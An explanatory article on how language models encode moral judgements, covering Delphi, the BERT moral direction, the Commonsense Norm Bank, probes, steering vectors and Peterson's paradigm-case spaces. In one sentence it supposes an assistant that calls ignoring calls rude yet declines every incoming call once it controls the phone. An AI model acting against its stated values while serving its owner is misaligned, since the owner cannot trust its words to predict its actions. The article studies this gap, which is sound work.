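# Learned representations of moral judgement and whose values they encode

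## How a moral judgement becomes a vector or a score

A moral representation is a number, or a list of numbers, that a computer model assigns to a described action to track how right or wrong people find it. Researchers obtain these representations from language models, which learn the patterns of written language from very large amounts of text, and from collections of verdicts, each of which is one person's judgement that a described action is right, wrong or acceptable. Some researchers have then used these numbers as a moral guide for chatbots and software agents.

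*Delphi* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presents a model of the same name that takes a short description of an action and returns 1 for good, 0 for discretionary (a matter for the person concerned) or −1 for bad. Delphi gave "Ignoring a phone call" a score of −1, with the comment "It's rude". "Ignoring my boss's phone call" also scored −1. When the researchers added "if I'm in a meeting", the score rose to 0 and the comment changed to "It's okay". Delphi computes these scores from the words in the description, after training on a great many examples of what people had said about other actions, and nobody wrote a rule about telephones or meetings into it.

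### Sentences as points in a space

Software of this kind can only calculate with numbers, so it must first convert a sentence into numbers. An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model uses to represent a word or a sentence. *Morality is Non-Binary* (Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah, 2024) uses 1,024 numbers for each sentence. These are the coordinates of a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. A single coordinate usually has no meaning that a person could name. Training places sentences of similar meaning close together, so the information is in the point's position relative to other points.

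That closeness takes work to achieve. Researchers used to get one vector per sentence by averaging the word-level outputs of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) reports that the results were often worse than averages of much simpler word vectors. The remedy was further training on sentences. One common method, contrastive learning, moves the vectors of similar sentences closer together and those of dissimilar sentences further apart. Whoever supplies the pairs therefore decides what counts as similar, and if sentences are paired because they share a moral label, their vectors will tend to group by moral label.

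The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings **u** and **v** it is

cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖),

where **u** · **v** (the dot product) means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and ‖**u**‖ is the length of **u**. The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

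Cosine similarity compares two sentences. To rank many sentences on one scale, a researcher projects their embeddings onto a direction **m**, a vector of length 1, by computing **u** · **m** for each embedding **u**. The result is the position where a perpendicular from **u** meets the line through **m**. If the line runs from actions that people condemn to actions they approve of, that position is a moral score. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, found such a line, a "moral direction", among BERT's sentence embeddings. "Killing" scored −0.9 on it and "killing time" 0.4.

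### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and only two dimensions to keep the arithmetic short. A researcher averages the embeddings of several actions that people approve of and gets (2, 1.5), then does the same for actions that people condemn and gets (−2, −1.5). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (4, 3). That vector has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction **m** = (0.8, 0.6). The researcher then projects three new actions onto **m**.

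| Action | Embedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a friend move house | (3, 1) | 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 | 3.0 |
| Ignoring the boss's call while in a meeting | (−1, 2) | 0.8 × (−1) + 0.6 × 2 | 0.4 |
| Ignoring the boss's call | (−2, 1) | 0.8 × (−2) + 0.6 × 1 | −1.0 |

The ranking looks sensible. The two phone-call sentences have a high cosine similarity (0.8), as expected, because they share most of their words. They still fall on opposite sides of zero because projection keeps only a sentence's position along **m**.

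The same property has a drawback. Suppose "lending a colleague a pen" has the embedding (0.5, 0). It scores 0.4, the same as ignoring the boss in a meeting, although the two embeddings point in quite different directions (cosine similarity about −0.45). A user who has only the score cannot tell the two actions apart.

Researchers often rescale such scores to fall between −1 and 1 by dividing each by the largest absolute value in the set, which here gives 1.0, 0.13 and −0.33. Each rescaled score therefore depends on the other actions in the set. Adding an action that scores −10 would change the ignored call's score from −0.33 to −0.1, even if nobody's opinion of it had changed. Schramowski and colleagues scaled their scores by the one for killing people, so that action scores exactly −1.

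### Fine-tuning, probes and steering

Researchers can also train a model to produce the label itself, without looking for a direction. They do this by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing model on a narrower set of examples. For a moral model, each example pairs a description with somebody's verdict. The model produces a label, and an algorithm measures how far the label is from the verdict, then makes small changes to the model's weights (the internal numbers that govern its calculations) to reduce the gap. In *Can machines learn morality?*, their revised account of Delphi, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) started from a model with 11 billion weights, drew on a collection of 1.7 million judgements, and trained the model for about 72 hours.

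A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probe as a separate classifier that learns to predict some property of the text from those activations. The probe does not change the model. The simplest kind computes **w** · **h** + b, where **h** is the vector of activations and the probe learns the weights **w** and the constant b. A positive result means the probe predicts that the property is present. Rescaled to length 1, **w** is a direction. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes such probes for six moral concerns, including care and fairness, at each of 16 layers, for a total of 96 directions per model. The probes learn from examples that contrast morally loaded sentences with neutral ones, so a high score on the care direction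 indicates that a sentence is about care or harm, not whether the action in it is right.

Steering changes what the model does. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, break it into three steps: choose a concept, compute a vector for it in activation space, and add that vector to the activations while the model generates text. Steering does not alter the weights, as fine-tuning does, or the input, as prompting does, and its effect ends when the operator stops adding the vector. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies steering to morality, using vectors built from contrasting short stories, and measures how the model's moral behaviour shifts.

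In the two-dimensional example, adding twice **m**, or (1.6, 1.2), to the ignored call at (−2, 1) moves it to (−0.4, 2.2) and raises its score from −1.0 to 1.0. If the second coordinate also tracks how formal a sentence is, the same push has an unintended effect, raising formality from 1 to 2.2. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) illustrates the problem with three independent concepts in a plane, which cannot all be at right angles to each other, so a push along one must change another. Real models have thousands of dimensions, but they also represent a great many overlapping features. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) adds that a direction computed from limited examples can pick up whatever else varied along with the concept. If most of the condemned actions in a sample are violent, the "moral" direction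 may partly represent violence.

Projection, linear probes and steering all assume that models represent concepts linearly, as directions in a vector space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of this hypothesis, in which some features are approximately linear, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all are. Ostermann and colleagues rely only on approximate linearity that is stable enough for interventions to work, which seems the safer assumption. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) raises a more radical doubt. It proposes that a direction reflects the spread of answers the model is likely to give, and matches a human concept only to the extent that the researcher's labels line up with those answers. The proposal is very recent, but if it holds up, a "moral direction" would primarily describe the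 model's probable answers and would relate to morality only through the labels.

### What a moral score is evidence of

A score of −1 for ignoring a phone call can look like evidence of what information the model contains about people's moral opinions, what verdict it gives when asked, what values its behavior shows, or whether ignoring the call is in fact wrong. The answers to these four questions can differ.

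Researchers use probes to find out what information a model holds. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the model, but Belinkov stresses that it does not show that the model uses it. Probes can decode a good deal even from networks with random weights. One safeguard is to train the same probe on scrambled labels. If it does almost as well on those, it has probably memorised its examples.

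A model may hold more information about moral judgement than its answers show. When Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for moral judgements without giving it any examples, it agreed with the human labels 60.2% of the time. With thirty worked examples in the prompt and no change to the weights, agreement rose to 82.8%. Some of that gain may come from learning the expected form of answer. But thirty examples seem too few to supply all the moral opinion needed for a test set drawn from everyday life, so much of it was presumably in the model already.

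A program's stated moral judgements can be a poor guide to the values its behaviour shows. For example, an assistant program might say that it is rude to ignore a phone call, but decline every incoming call once its owner puts it in charge of the telephone.

A descriptive claim is about what people judge to be right, while a normative claim is about what is right. "Most of these annotators find it rude to ignore a phone call" is descriptive, and one can check it by asking the annotators (the people, often paid online workers, who supply the verdicts for training). "It is wrong to ignore a phone call" is normative, and a survey alone cannot establish it. Schramowski and colleagues state that language models "do not offer a view on what is actually right or wrong". Their terminology can mislead, because they call behaviour "normative" when it conforms to a society's norms, which philosophers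 would call a descriptive matter.

Reports of Delphi's main result show how easily agreement with annotators can be confused with moral correctness. *Can machines learn morality?* (Jiang et al.) says that Delphi predicts "the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time. The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang et al.), accurately describes the same figure as the rate at which Delphi's predictions match the crowdworkers' labels. Both papers call the project descriptive, and the earlier one notes that some philosophers would draw normative conclusions from data of this kind, though only with further argument.

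### Moral Foundations Theory

A single score also leaves out why people object. Delphi gives −1 for ignoring a call from one's boss and −1 for ignoring a call from a friend, yet the boss's call plausibly raises a question of authority and the friend's a question of care or loyalty. Many researchers who want to record such differences turn to Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory associated with Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham. It holds that people base their moral judgements on a small set of innate concerns, each of which pairs a virtue with a vice. Park and colleagues list five:

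- care, against harm
- fairness, against cheating
- loyalty to one's own circle, against betrayal
- authority, meaning respect for authority and tradition, against subversion
- purity, which other authors call sanctity, against degradation

Psychologists group care and fairness as individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as binding foundations, because they hold groups together. Later versions of moral foundations theory add liberty, as opposed to oppression, which has no settled place in this division.

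The theory describes what people appeal to when they make moral judgements, without ranking those appeals as better or worse. It is useful for moral representations because it accounts for disagreement. Two people can see the same foundations at stake in a case and weigh them differently. In Park and colleagues' example of immigration, one person gives priority to equal opportunity and another to preserving a shared identity. A model can record that fairness and loyalty are both at stake, but someone has to choose the weights that combine them into a single score.

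To assess any moral representation, we need to know what it is for, whose judgements it encodes and how it represents disagreement. A score that is good enough to steer a text-game character away from theft may be far from good enough for advising a person. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi's scores come mainly from the judgements of educated, white online workers in the United States. A zero from Delphi means that the choice is up to the individual, whereas a zero on the scale that Schramowski and colleagues used for their human participants means that people split evenly between yes and no. Eating meat scored 0.0 among the 29 students in their local study and 0.8 among the 234 people they surveyed online, but the score they computed from BERT was −0.6.

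## Single scores from wrong to right

Researchers have obtained one-dimensional moral scores in two ways. Some take a language model with no training on moral verdicts and look for a line among its embeddings that runs from condemned actions to approved ones, as in the MoralDirection method of Schramowski and colleagues. Others train a model on a large collection of verdicts until its answers match them, as with Delphi. The approaches overlap, because researchers looking for a line must first choose the words that define it, and much of the accuracy of a model trained on verdicts comes from its earlier training on ordinary text.

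### The Moral Choice Machine

The search for a line grew out of an earlier system called the Moral Choice Machine, which members of the same research group in Darmstadt described in 2019 and 2020. It compares a question with two possible answers. To score "kill people", the researchers turn the phrase into a question, "Should I kill people?", and compute an embedding for the question and one for each of the answers "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not". If **u** is the embedding of the question, **a** that of the yes answer and **b** that of the no answer, then

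score = cos(**a**, **u**) − cos(**b**, **u**).

A positive score means the question lies closer to the yes answer. If the similarities were 0.58 for yes and 0.64 for no (invented numbers), the score would be −0.06.

A single wording could easily give an odd result, so the researchers use ten question templates and average the scores. The templates include "Is it okay to …?", "May I …?", "Is it recommended to …?", "Is it polite to …?" and "Is it exemplary to …?". The same act can get different answers to these questions. Leaving a dinner without thanking the host is allowed but not polite, and paying a parking fine on time is recommended but not exemplary. The average mixes permission, manners, advice and morality, and a user who sees only the final score cannot tell how much each contributed.

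This method was already close to using a moral direction. If **û**, **â** and **b̂** are the three vectors rescaled to length 1, the score equals **û** · (**â** − **b̂**), a projection onto the difference between the yes and no answers. Seven of the ten templates share the answers "Yes, it is" and "No, it is not", and the other three each have their own, so the averaged score uses four such directions. The method also assumes that a question lies closer to the answer people would give. This is fairly bold, because embeddings place sentences of similar meaning close together, and a question does not mean the same as its answer.

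Schramowski and colleagues accept that the method works for single verbs, but they note that every input had to be a question with a pair of answers, and that nobody had checked whether the scores were still valid when a phrase gave the verb context, as "killing time" does for "killing".

### Finding the MoralDirection

Their replacement takes the direction from the embeddings of many verbs and doesn't use the answers. The idea came from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who in 2016 had found a gender direction in word embeddings. They took pairs of words, subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair, and looked for what the differences had in common. Right and wrong actions are harder to pair (it is hard to name the exact opposite of stealing), so Schramowski and colleagues used sets of verbs instead.

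1. Choose the verbs. The researchers took them from lists of "Dos" and "Don'ts" that the Moral Choice Machine had produced, and added others that fell in between. Their methods section gives a total of 54, but their supplement lists 64. Of these, 24 are kind or pleasant ("smile", "hug", "thank"), 24 are harmful ("poison", "bully", "torture"), and the other 16 are a mixed group that includes "eat", "travel", "lie" and "divorce".
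2. Put each verb into the ten question templates, which gives questions such as "Should I lie?" and "Is it okay to lie?".
3. Compute a sentence embedding for each question, using the Sentence-BERT method on the large version of BERT, and average the ten embeddings. Each verb now has one vector.
4. Run a principal component analysis on these vectors and keep the first component, a vector **m** of length 1.
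5. Score any new phrase by taking the dot product of its embedding with **m**.

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a cloud of points is most spread out. If **x**₁, **x**₂ and so on are the verb vectors and **x̄** is their average, the first component is the vector **w** of length 1 that maximises the sum of (**w** · (**x**ᵢ − **x̄**))². The second component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Each component's share of the total spread is called its variance explained.

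The analysis uses no labels, and it cannot determine which end of the line is bad because **w** and −**w** fit the points equally well. A researcher has to see where "torture" landed and call that end negative.

Once **m** is fixed, the user no longer needs the templates. Schramowski and colleagues scored both bare phrases and full questions, and the scores for the bare phrases matched people's answers slightly better.

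In BERT, the first component explained 25.64% of the variance. The researchers incorrectly call this "the majority of variance", though they also admit that the figure could look low. It is still much more than chance would produce, since this many verbs allow more than fifty components, and an even split would give each less than 2%. The rest of the variance reflects other differences between verbs. The second and third components had almost no correlation with people's moral answers (0.03 and −0.01), which supports using a single line.

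The researchers found no clear single direction in the Universal Sentence Encoder, the older system behind the Moral Choice Machine, where the first component explained 12.11% of the variance and the second 7.86%. They infer that better language models have clearer moral directions, but a comparison of so few models is weak evidence for a trend.

### How well the direction matches people's answers

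To test the scores, Schramowski and colleagues asked 29 students in Darmstadt 117 yes-or-no questions. Twenty-three were about a verb alone, such as "kill" or "love", and most of the others added context, as in "love my parents". The context made a statistically significant difference to the students' answers, so a score that depended only on the verb could not have matched them well. The researchers then asked the same questions of people in ten countries through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and kept the answers of 234 of them. They rescaled the share of yes answers to each question to run from −1 (everybody said no) to 1 (everybody said yes).

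BERT's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the students' scores and 0.79 with the online participants' scores. The squares of these correlations mean that a straight-line fit to BERT's scores accounts for a little over 60% of the variation in the human scores. Nobody had trained BERT on moral verdicts, so this is good evidence that ordinary text contains a lot of information about what people approve of.

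The correlation makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The questions range from greeting guests to harming strangers, so a score that only separated approved actions from condemned ones would already correlate well. Some of the individual scores are much less convincing.

| Action | BERT's score | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting my guests | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
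| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Having fun | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Stealing money | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Harming strangers | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.6 |

BERT scores killing time well above helping old people, while both groups of participants rated helping old people higher. The researchers published 26 sample actions, including these eight. The students on balance approved of ten of the 26, and among those ten the correlation between BERT's scores and theirs is about −0.15. Ten hand-picked actions are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the result suggests that much of the 0.78 comes from the gap between good and bad actions, and rather little from how BERT orders the good ones.

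A second test of finer distinctions used 966 pairs of sentences from a published dataset of everyday moral scenarios. In each pair, a small change of wording reverses the verdict. In one, somebody shoots at either a paper target or a person 100 feet away. BERT's direction gave the higher score to the better option in 84.16% of the pairs, while guessing would get half right. The method had no access to the dataset's training examples in this test.

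The moral direction also did better than prompting BERT directly. BERT was originally trained to fill in missing words, so the researchers gave it sentences such as "Harming strangers is a … behaviour" and looked at the most likely completions. Excluding "common", which came up for nearly every sentence, the top three here were "dangerous", "normal" and "natural". The same action scored −1.0 on the moral direction. At least in this case, the embeddings contained information about people's disapproval that the completions did not show.

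The researchers could not look for a direction in GPT-3 because its owner did not give outsiders access to its internal numbers. Instead, they asked it yes-or-no questions, after giving it "Should I kill?" and "Should I love?" with answers as examples. Its answers agreed with the majority of participants 86.48% of the time, compared with 53.98% for a random baseline.

### What the choice of verbs decides

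People chose the verbs for the analysis, so the moral direction found in BERT could depend on their choice. To check how much this mattered, Schramowski and colleagues ran the same analysis on 64 verbs drawn at random from the 1,000 most common in English, then repeated it twice with fresh draws.

| Verbs | Variance explained by the first component | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the researchers | 25.64% | 0.78 |
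| Random set 1 | 14.59% | 0.64 |
| Random set 2 | 15.48% | 0.60 |
| Random set 3 | 14.11% | −0.01 |

The third set failed completely, even though it happened to contain "kill", "protest" and "confess". BERT and its embeddings were the same in all four runs, so the moral information cannot have disappeared from the model. Instead, the analysis picked out a different direction.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that embeddings have only two coordinates, the first for how much people approve of an action and the second for how much physical effort it takes. Four verbs at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) differ mostly in approval, so the first principal component is the approval axis, which explains 90% of the variance. Four other verbs at (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3) differ mostly in effort, so their first component is the effort axis. Their first coordinate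 still encodes approval, but a researcher who keeps only the first component discards it.

The method finds a moral line when the verbs differ more in moral standing than in anything else. The researchers ensured this by choosing many kind verbs and many cruel ones, which is a light form of labelling. Schramowski and colleagues reasonably call the verbs "few-shot examples", but in their abstract they describe rating phrases "without explicitly training" the model for the task, which a reader could easily take to mean that the scale emerged without human guidance.

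The random sets also provide some evidence in the researchers' favour. Two of the three gave correlations of 0.60 or more although they weren't selected for moral content, which suggests that approval and disapproval are among the larger differences between common English verbs. Three sets are too few to show how often a random set would correlate this strongly.

The choice of kind and cruel verbs matters much less. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a new set of Dos and Don'ts that shared no verbs with the original, the scores on the two directions had a correlation of 0.92. But both sets came from lists that the Moral Choice Machine had produced, so any slant in those lists would affect both directions in the same way, and the high correlation would not reveal it.

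The chosen verbs also leave some doubt about what the line measures. "Relax", "cuddle" and "cheer" are pleasant, but few people would call them morally good, so a line from "torture" to "cuddle" might measure pleasantness about as well as it measures morality. Someone who thought of morality mainly as duty or piety would also have chosen different verbs. Murder would probably score about the same on their line, but divorce might not.

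### The Commonsense Norm Bank

The second approach makes the human contribution explicit by collecting people's verdicts and training a model to reproduce them. Jiang and colleagues preferred this to writing down moral rules because programs are bad at applying abstract rules to messy situations, especially when rules conflict, and because a large set of other people's verdicts leaves less room for the researchers' own values. They trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that studying people's judgements on many cases could reveal their moral principles.

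Their collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million examples. The researchers did not gather these verdicts themselves. They combined four existing datasets.

| Source | Examples in the Norm Bank | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Everyday situations with rules of thumb about how to behave |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short narratives, each with a moral and an immoral action |
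| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Online posts, with labels for offensive or lewd implications |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Short scenarios with a clear-cut verdict |

Nearly nine-tenths of the examples come from Social Chemistry, so how its contributors wrote their rules of thumb strongly influenced everything Delphi learned. The other three sources matter mainly for the kinds of cases Social Chemistry lacks.

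The four datasets had different formats, so Jiang and colleagues converted them all into queries with answers, of two main kinds. In the free-form kind, with about 1.2 million examples, the query describes an action. The answer classifies it as good, discretionary or bad and adds a short comment such as "it's rude". In the yes/no kind, with 478,000 examples, the query is a moral claim and the answer agrees or disagrees with it.

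Social Chemistry includes the rule of thumb "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". For yes/no examples, a semi-automatic procedure reverses the judgement to give "it is rude to protect the feelings of others". The original statement gets the answer "yes, it is kind", and the reversed one gets "no, it is kind". For free-form examples, the researchers use the action as the query and the judgement as the answer. They also make longer versions by adding the situation or the person's intention, turn descriptions into questions ("Should I yell at my co-worker?"), and vary the punctuation, capitals and verb forms so that the model learns to handle untidy input.

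The figure of 1.7 million therefore overstates how many separate judgements people made, since one annotator's verdict on one action can appear in several versions. The researchers also made decisions of their own when converting the data. Some sources had class labels but no comments, so the researchers derived comments from the labels, in some cases using a handwritten list. The annotators for Social Bias Frames had marked whether a post had offensive implications. Jiang and colleagues turned each post into the action of saying or posting it, and used the offensiveness label as the moral verdict. This is reasonable for most such posts, but it was the researchers' decision rather than the annotators'.

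Jiang and colleagues also deliberately define morality broadly in the Norm Bank. They cite psychologists who hold that no coherent boundary separates moral rules from social conventions, so they include etiquette as well as cruelty. The ten templates of the Moral Choice Machine had a similar effect because they included "Is it polite to …?" alongside "Is it okay to …?". In both approaches, "wrong" covers much that many people would call merely rude.

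### Building and testing Delphi

Delphi was trained in three stages. The first produced T5, a Google language model with 11 billion weights. A team that included three of Delphi's developers then trained T5 on a range of common-sense question-and-answer tests to produce UNICORN, and Jiang and colleagues trained UNICORN on the Norm Bank to produce Delphi. They started from UNICORN because moral verdicts often depend on knowledge of how the world works. For example, a program cannot judge whether it is all right to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin unless it has some information about electricity.

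For each query, the trained model writes a class and a comment, each marked by tags. The training examples specify this format, so nobody has to search for a direction afterwards.

The researchers measured Delphi's 92.8% accuracy on 1,000 examples they had kept out of its training. They paid three people per example to judge whether Delphi's answer was plausible, and took the majority view. People may find an answer plausible even if the original annotator gave a different one, so the figure is not strictly a rate of agreement with the original labels. The difference is probably small, since the researchers also report 93.2% in a separate experiment on training set size, which appears to use automatic scoring.

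The automatic scoring also has a weakness. The researchers use both a three-way comparison and a two-way one, which merges "good" and "discretionary" into a single positive class because the boundary between them is often unclear. The two-way score therefore does not penalise a model for calling every kind act merely permissible.

When trained on only 0.1% of the training examples, fewer than 2,000, Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy. Training on the full set, a thousand times as many, added about six percentage points. UNICORN must therefore have contained most of what the task required before it was trained on any verdicts from the Norm Bank, and the first few hundred examples presumably taught it how to express this in the required form. That fits the BERT result, where a few dozen verbs were enough to find a useful line. The remaining six points still matter, because they cut the error rate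 from 13.1% to 6.8%.

The kind of example mattered too. Training on a mixture that included detailed actions, such as "speaking loudly in a library", gave 89.7% accuracy. Training only on simple actions, such as "speaking", gave 87.1%, even though that set was seven times as large.

To see how Delphi coped with added detail, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations that build on simple actions step by step. The examples in Jiang and colleagues' preprint include a series about mowing the lawn:

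- during the daytime: "It's expected"
- late at night: "It's rude"
- late at night if you live in the middle of nowhere: "It's okay"
- late at night when your neighbours are in town: "It's rude"
- using a broken mower: "It's bad"
- using a broken mower that got fixed: "It's okay"

Delphi beat GPT-3 by 16.1% in accuracy on these situations. When the researchers added a detail to a situation, Delphi's verdict moved in the same direction as their participants' verdicts in every case, and by a matching amount in 74.5% of cases. A model that only recognised good and bad words could hardly have done this, because a detail such as "late at night" contains neither. But the researchers wrote the situations themselves, and 259 situations cover only a small part of what people do. They also report that Delphi made mistakes on unusual queries such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs", which few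 people would find difficult to judge.

They also tested whether the training carried over to explicit moral theories. The ETHICS benchmark has separate tasks for justice, duty-based ethics, virtue, utilitarianism and common-sense morality. After each model was trained on 100 more examples per task, Delphi was between 2.5% and 100.9% more accurate, in relative terms, than T5 and UNICORN. The range is so wide that the average benefit is hard to judge.

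### Comparisons with general-purpose models

Jiang and colleagues set Delphi's 92.8% against several models from OpenAI that had no special moral training.

| Model | Released | Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | None | 60.2% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 30 | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | None | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | None | 79.5% |
| Delphi | 2021 | Trained on the Norm Bank | 92.8% |

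Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training leaves language models with a limited moral sense, and that developers should teach them morality explicitly. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because Delphi had trained on a vast number of examples from the same collection as the test items, with the same classes and style of comment, while GPT-4 had seen none of them. Any model with that advantage should do better.

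GPT-3 with thirty examples also scored higher than GPT-4 without any. This is probably because the examples taught GPT-3 the Norm Bank's conventions, such as when to call something discretionary. It seems unlikely that GPT-3 had more information about people's moral opinions than a much larger successor. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also had nearly identical results. If the remaining errors were mostly due to missing moral knowledge, GPT-4 would probably have scored higher.

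The newest model in the table dates from March 2023, so the gap of 13 percentage points is weak evidence about current systems. The accuracy of off-the-shelf models had already risen by 19 points between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. A fair test today would give a recent model a few dozen examples from the Norm Bank and ask people to rate its answers and Delphi's without knowing which was which. I doubt Delphi's would be rated higher.

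### What one number can carry

A single score is useful for ranking cases. A program can use it to pick the better of two options or reject anything below a threshold, and the developers of both systems did this with generated text. For these uses, BERT's continuous scale has an advantage over Delphi's three classes. As Schramowski and colleagues point out, a right-or-wrong label cannot distinguish lying to somebody from physically harming them.

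The tests don't show that the finer scale measures how serious a wrong is. The participants answered only yes or no, so the human scores record how many people object to an action, not how strongly. Among the students, stealing money and killing people both scored −1.0, because all or very nearly all of them said no. A high correlation with these scores can therefore show that BERT's line tracks how widely people condemn something, but not that it puts murder below theft. BERT does score killing people (−1.0) below stealing money (−0.7), but it also scores harming animals (−1.0) slightly below killing (−0.9).

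Delphi's comments include some of the reasons that a bare score leaves out, but not reliably. For example, it used the same word, "rude", for mowing the lawn with a mower stolen from a neighbour and for mowing late at night.

A single score loses the most information when two values conflict. Delphi's answer is "It's wrong" for "killing a bear" and "It's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child". Most people would agree with both answers. Jiang and colleagues explain that in the second case a rule against killing conflicts with a rule in favour of saving life, and that people who rank the two differently could reach different verdicts. Delphi's answer to "throwing a ball", where nothing is at stake, is also "It's okay".

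Suppose, with invented numbers, that killing the bear counts for −5 and saving the child for +5, on a scale where 0 means permissible. The total is 0. Throwing a ball involves neither consideration, so its total is also 0. For somebody who gives an animal's life twice as much weight, the bear case falls to −5 and the ball stays at 0. Nobody could predict from the two zeros alone which verdict would change, or explain what the disagreement is about. The model would have to keep the bear's life and the child's life as two separate numbers to make that possible.

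## Moral spaces with several dimensions

A moral space with several dimensions can keep separate the considerations that a single score adds together. Researchers have replaced the single score in three main ways. The philosopher Martin Peterson places whole cases in a space and uses their positions to decide which moral principle applies to each. Park and colleagues place sentences in a space according to the moral concerns they raise. A model called Value Kaleidoscope lists the values, rights and duties that bear on an action and rates each one.

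### Principles as regions around paradigm cases

Peterson set out his proposal in a 2017 book, *The Ethics of Technology*. It builds on Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, which treats a concept as a region in a space where greater distance means less similarity. Verheyen and Peterson (2020), in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, illustrate the theory with a child learning what a bird is. The child remembers a few typical birds and fish instead of memorising a definition, and she counts a penguin as a bird because it is more like a crow than like any typical fish.

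Peterson treats moral principles in the same way. He proposes five for technology, each of which states a condition that an action must meet to be right:

- cost-benefit: no alternative has a larger surplus of benefits over costs
- precaution: people take reasonable measures against uncertain but non-negligible threats
- sustainability: the action causes no significant long-term depletion of natural, social or economic resources
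- autonomy: it does not reduce the independence, self-governance or freedom of the people affected
- fairness: it does not lead to unfair inequalities among them

Each principle has at least one paradigm case, a typical case to which it clearly applies. The paradigm case for autonomy is internet censorship in China. To deal with a new case, the user finds the most similar paradigm case and applies its principle. This divides the space into a Voronoi tessellation, in which each region contains all the points closer to its own paradigm than to any other. The ethical basis is Aristotle's rule that we should treat like cases alike. Peterson has also recommended the method for autonomous machines, partly because engineers could use it without first writing a function that assigns a value to every outcome.

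Shea (2019), in a review of *The Ethics of Technology*, explains that a user can identify paradigm cases either by choosing a case that seems typical from the start or by collecting several cases to which the principle seems to apply and averaging their positions. Ideally, exactly one principle then decides each new case and the others get no weight, unlike in an approach that adds up the considerations on each side.

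The coordinates in this example are invented. The paradigm for the cost-benefit principle, a decision about which design improvements to make to cars, is at (1, 2). The paradigm for the precautionary principle, the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, is at (5, 5). A regulator's decision about whether to approve a new pesticide is at (4, 2).

| Paradigm | Calculation | Distance from the pesticide case |
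|---|---|---|
| Car design (cost-benefit) | √(3² + 0²) | 3.00 |
| *Challenger* (precaution) | √(1² + 3²) | 3.16 |

The car case is slightly closer, so the regulator should compare costs and benefits. The border between the two regions is the line 4x + 3y = 22.5. For the pesticide case, 4x + 3y is 22, so it is only just on the cost-benefit side. If people saw it as a little more like *Challenger* and it moved to (4, 2.5), only the precautionary principle would apply.

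It seems odd that such a small difference matters so much. Peterson softens the borders by allowing a principle to have several paradigms. Suppose a dispute over whether an industrial chemical causes cancer is a second paradigm for precaution, at (6, 1). It is only 2.24 from the pesticide case, so precaution applies to that case on a map that uses the chemical dispute in place of *Challenger*. Verheyen and Peterson suggest drawing a map for each combination of paradigms and counting how often a case falls under each principle. Here the pesticide case falls under each principle on half the maps. Peterson holds that where regions overlap in this way, an action can be right to some degree and wrong to some degree.

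Shea doubts that the method avoids weighing. He found that in Peterson's handling of actual cases, the need to balance competing factors returned in other forms, such as disputes about which paradigm is most similar. In the pesticide example, someone who cares a great deal about unknown risks will probably find the case more like *Challenger*, so that person has already weighed the factors in judging the similarity.

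### Similar in what respect?

In her 2017 review of *The Ethics of Technology*, Kristin Shrader-Frechette objects that it makes no sense to ask how morally similar two cases are without saying in what respect. One person might compare them by how catastrophic their consequences could be, and another by how fair they are. Their ratings would use the same scale but measure different things, so there would be little reason to average them. In another review of the book, *Martin Peterson* (2018), Gert-Jan Lokhorst raises the same question and lists over a hundred virtues that somebody might have in mind.

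Peterson responds in the book by asking why we should expect people to compare cases accurately along dimensions that somebody else has defined. He prefers to collect overall judgements of similarity and let the researcher work out afterwards which dimensions fit them. Shrader-Frechette replies that if people can't judge similarity in a named respect, there is little reason to expect them to do better when the respect is unnamed.

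People make overall comparisons of this kind. Most of us could say that two films are alike before we could say how. But people's overall impressions of moral similarity might have little in common, and only evidence about their actual judgements can show whether this is so.

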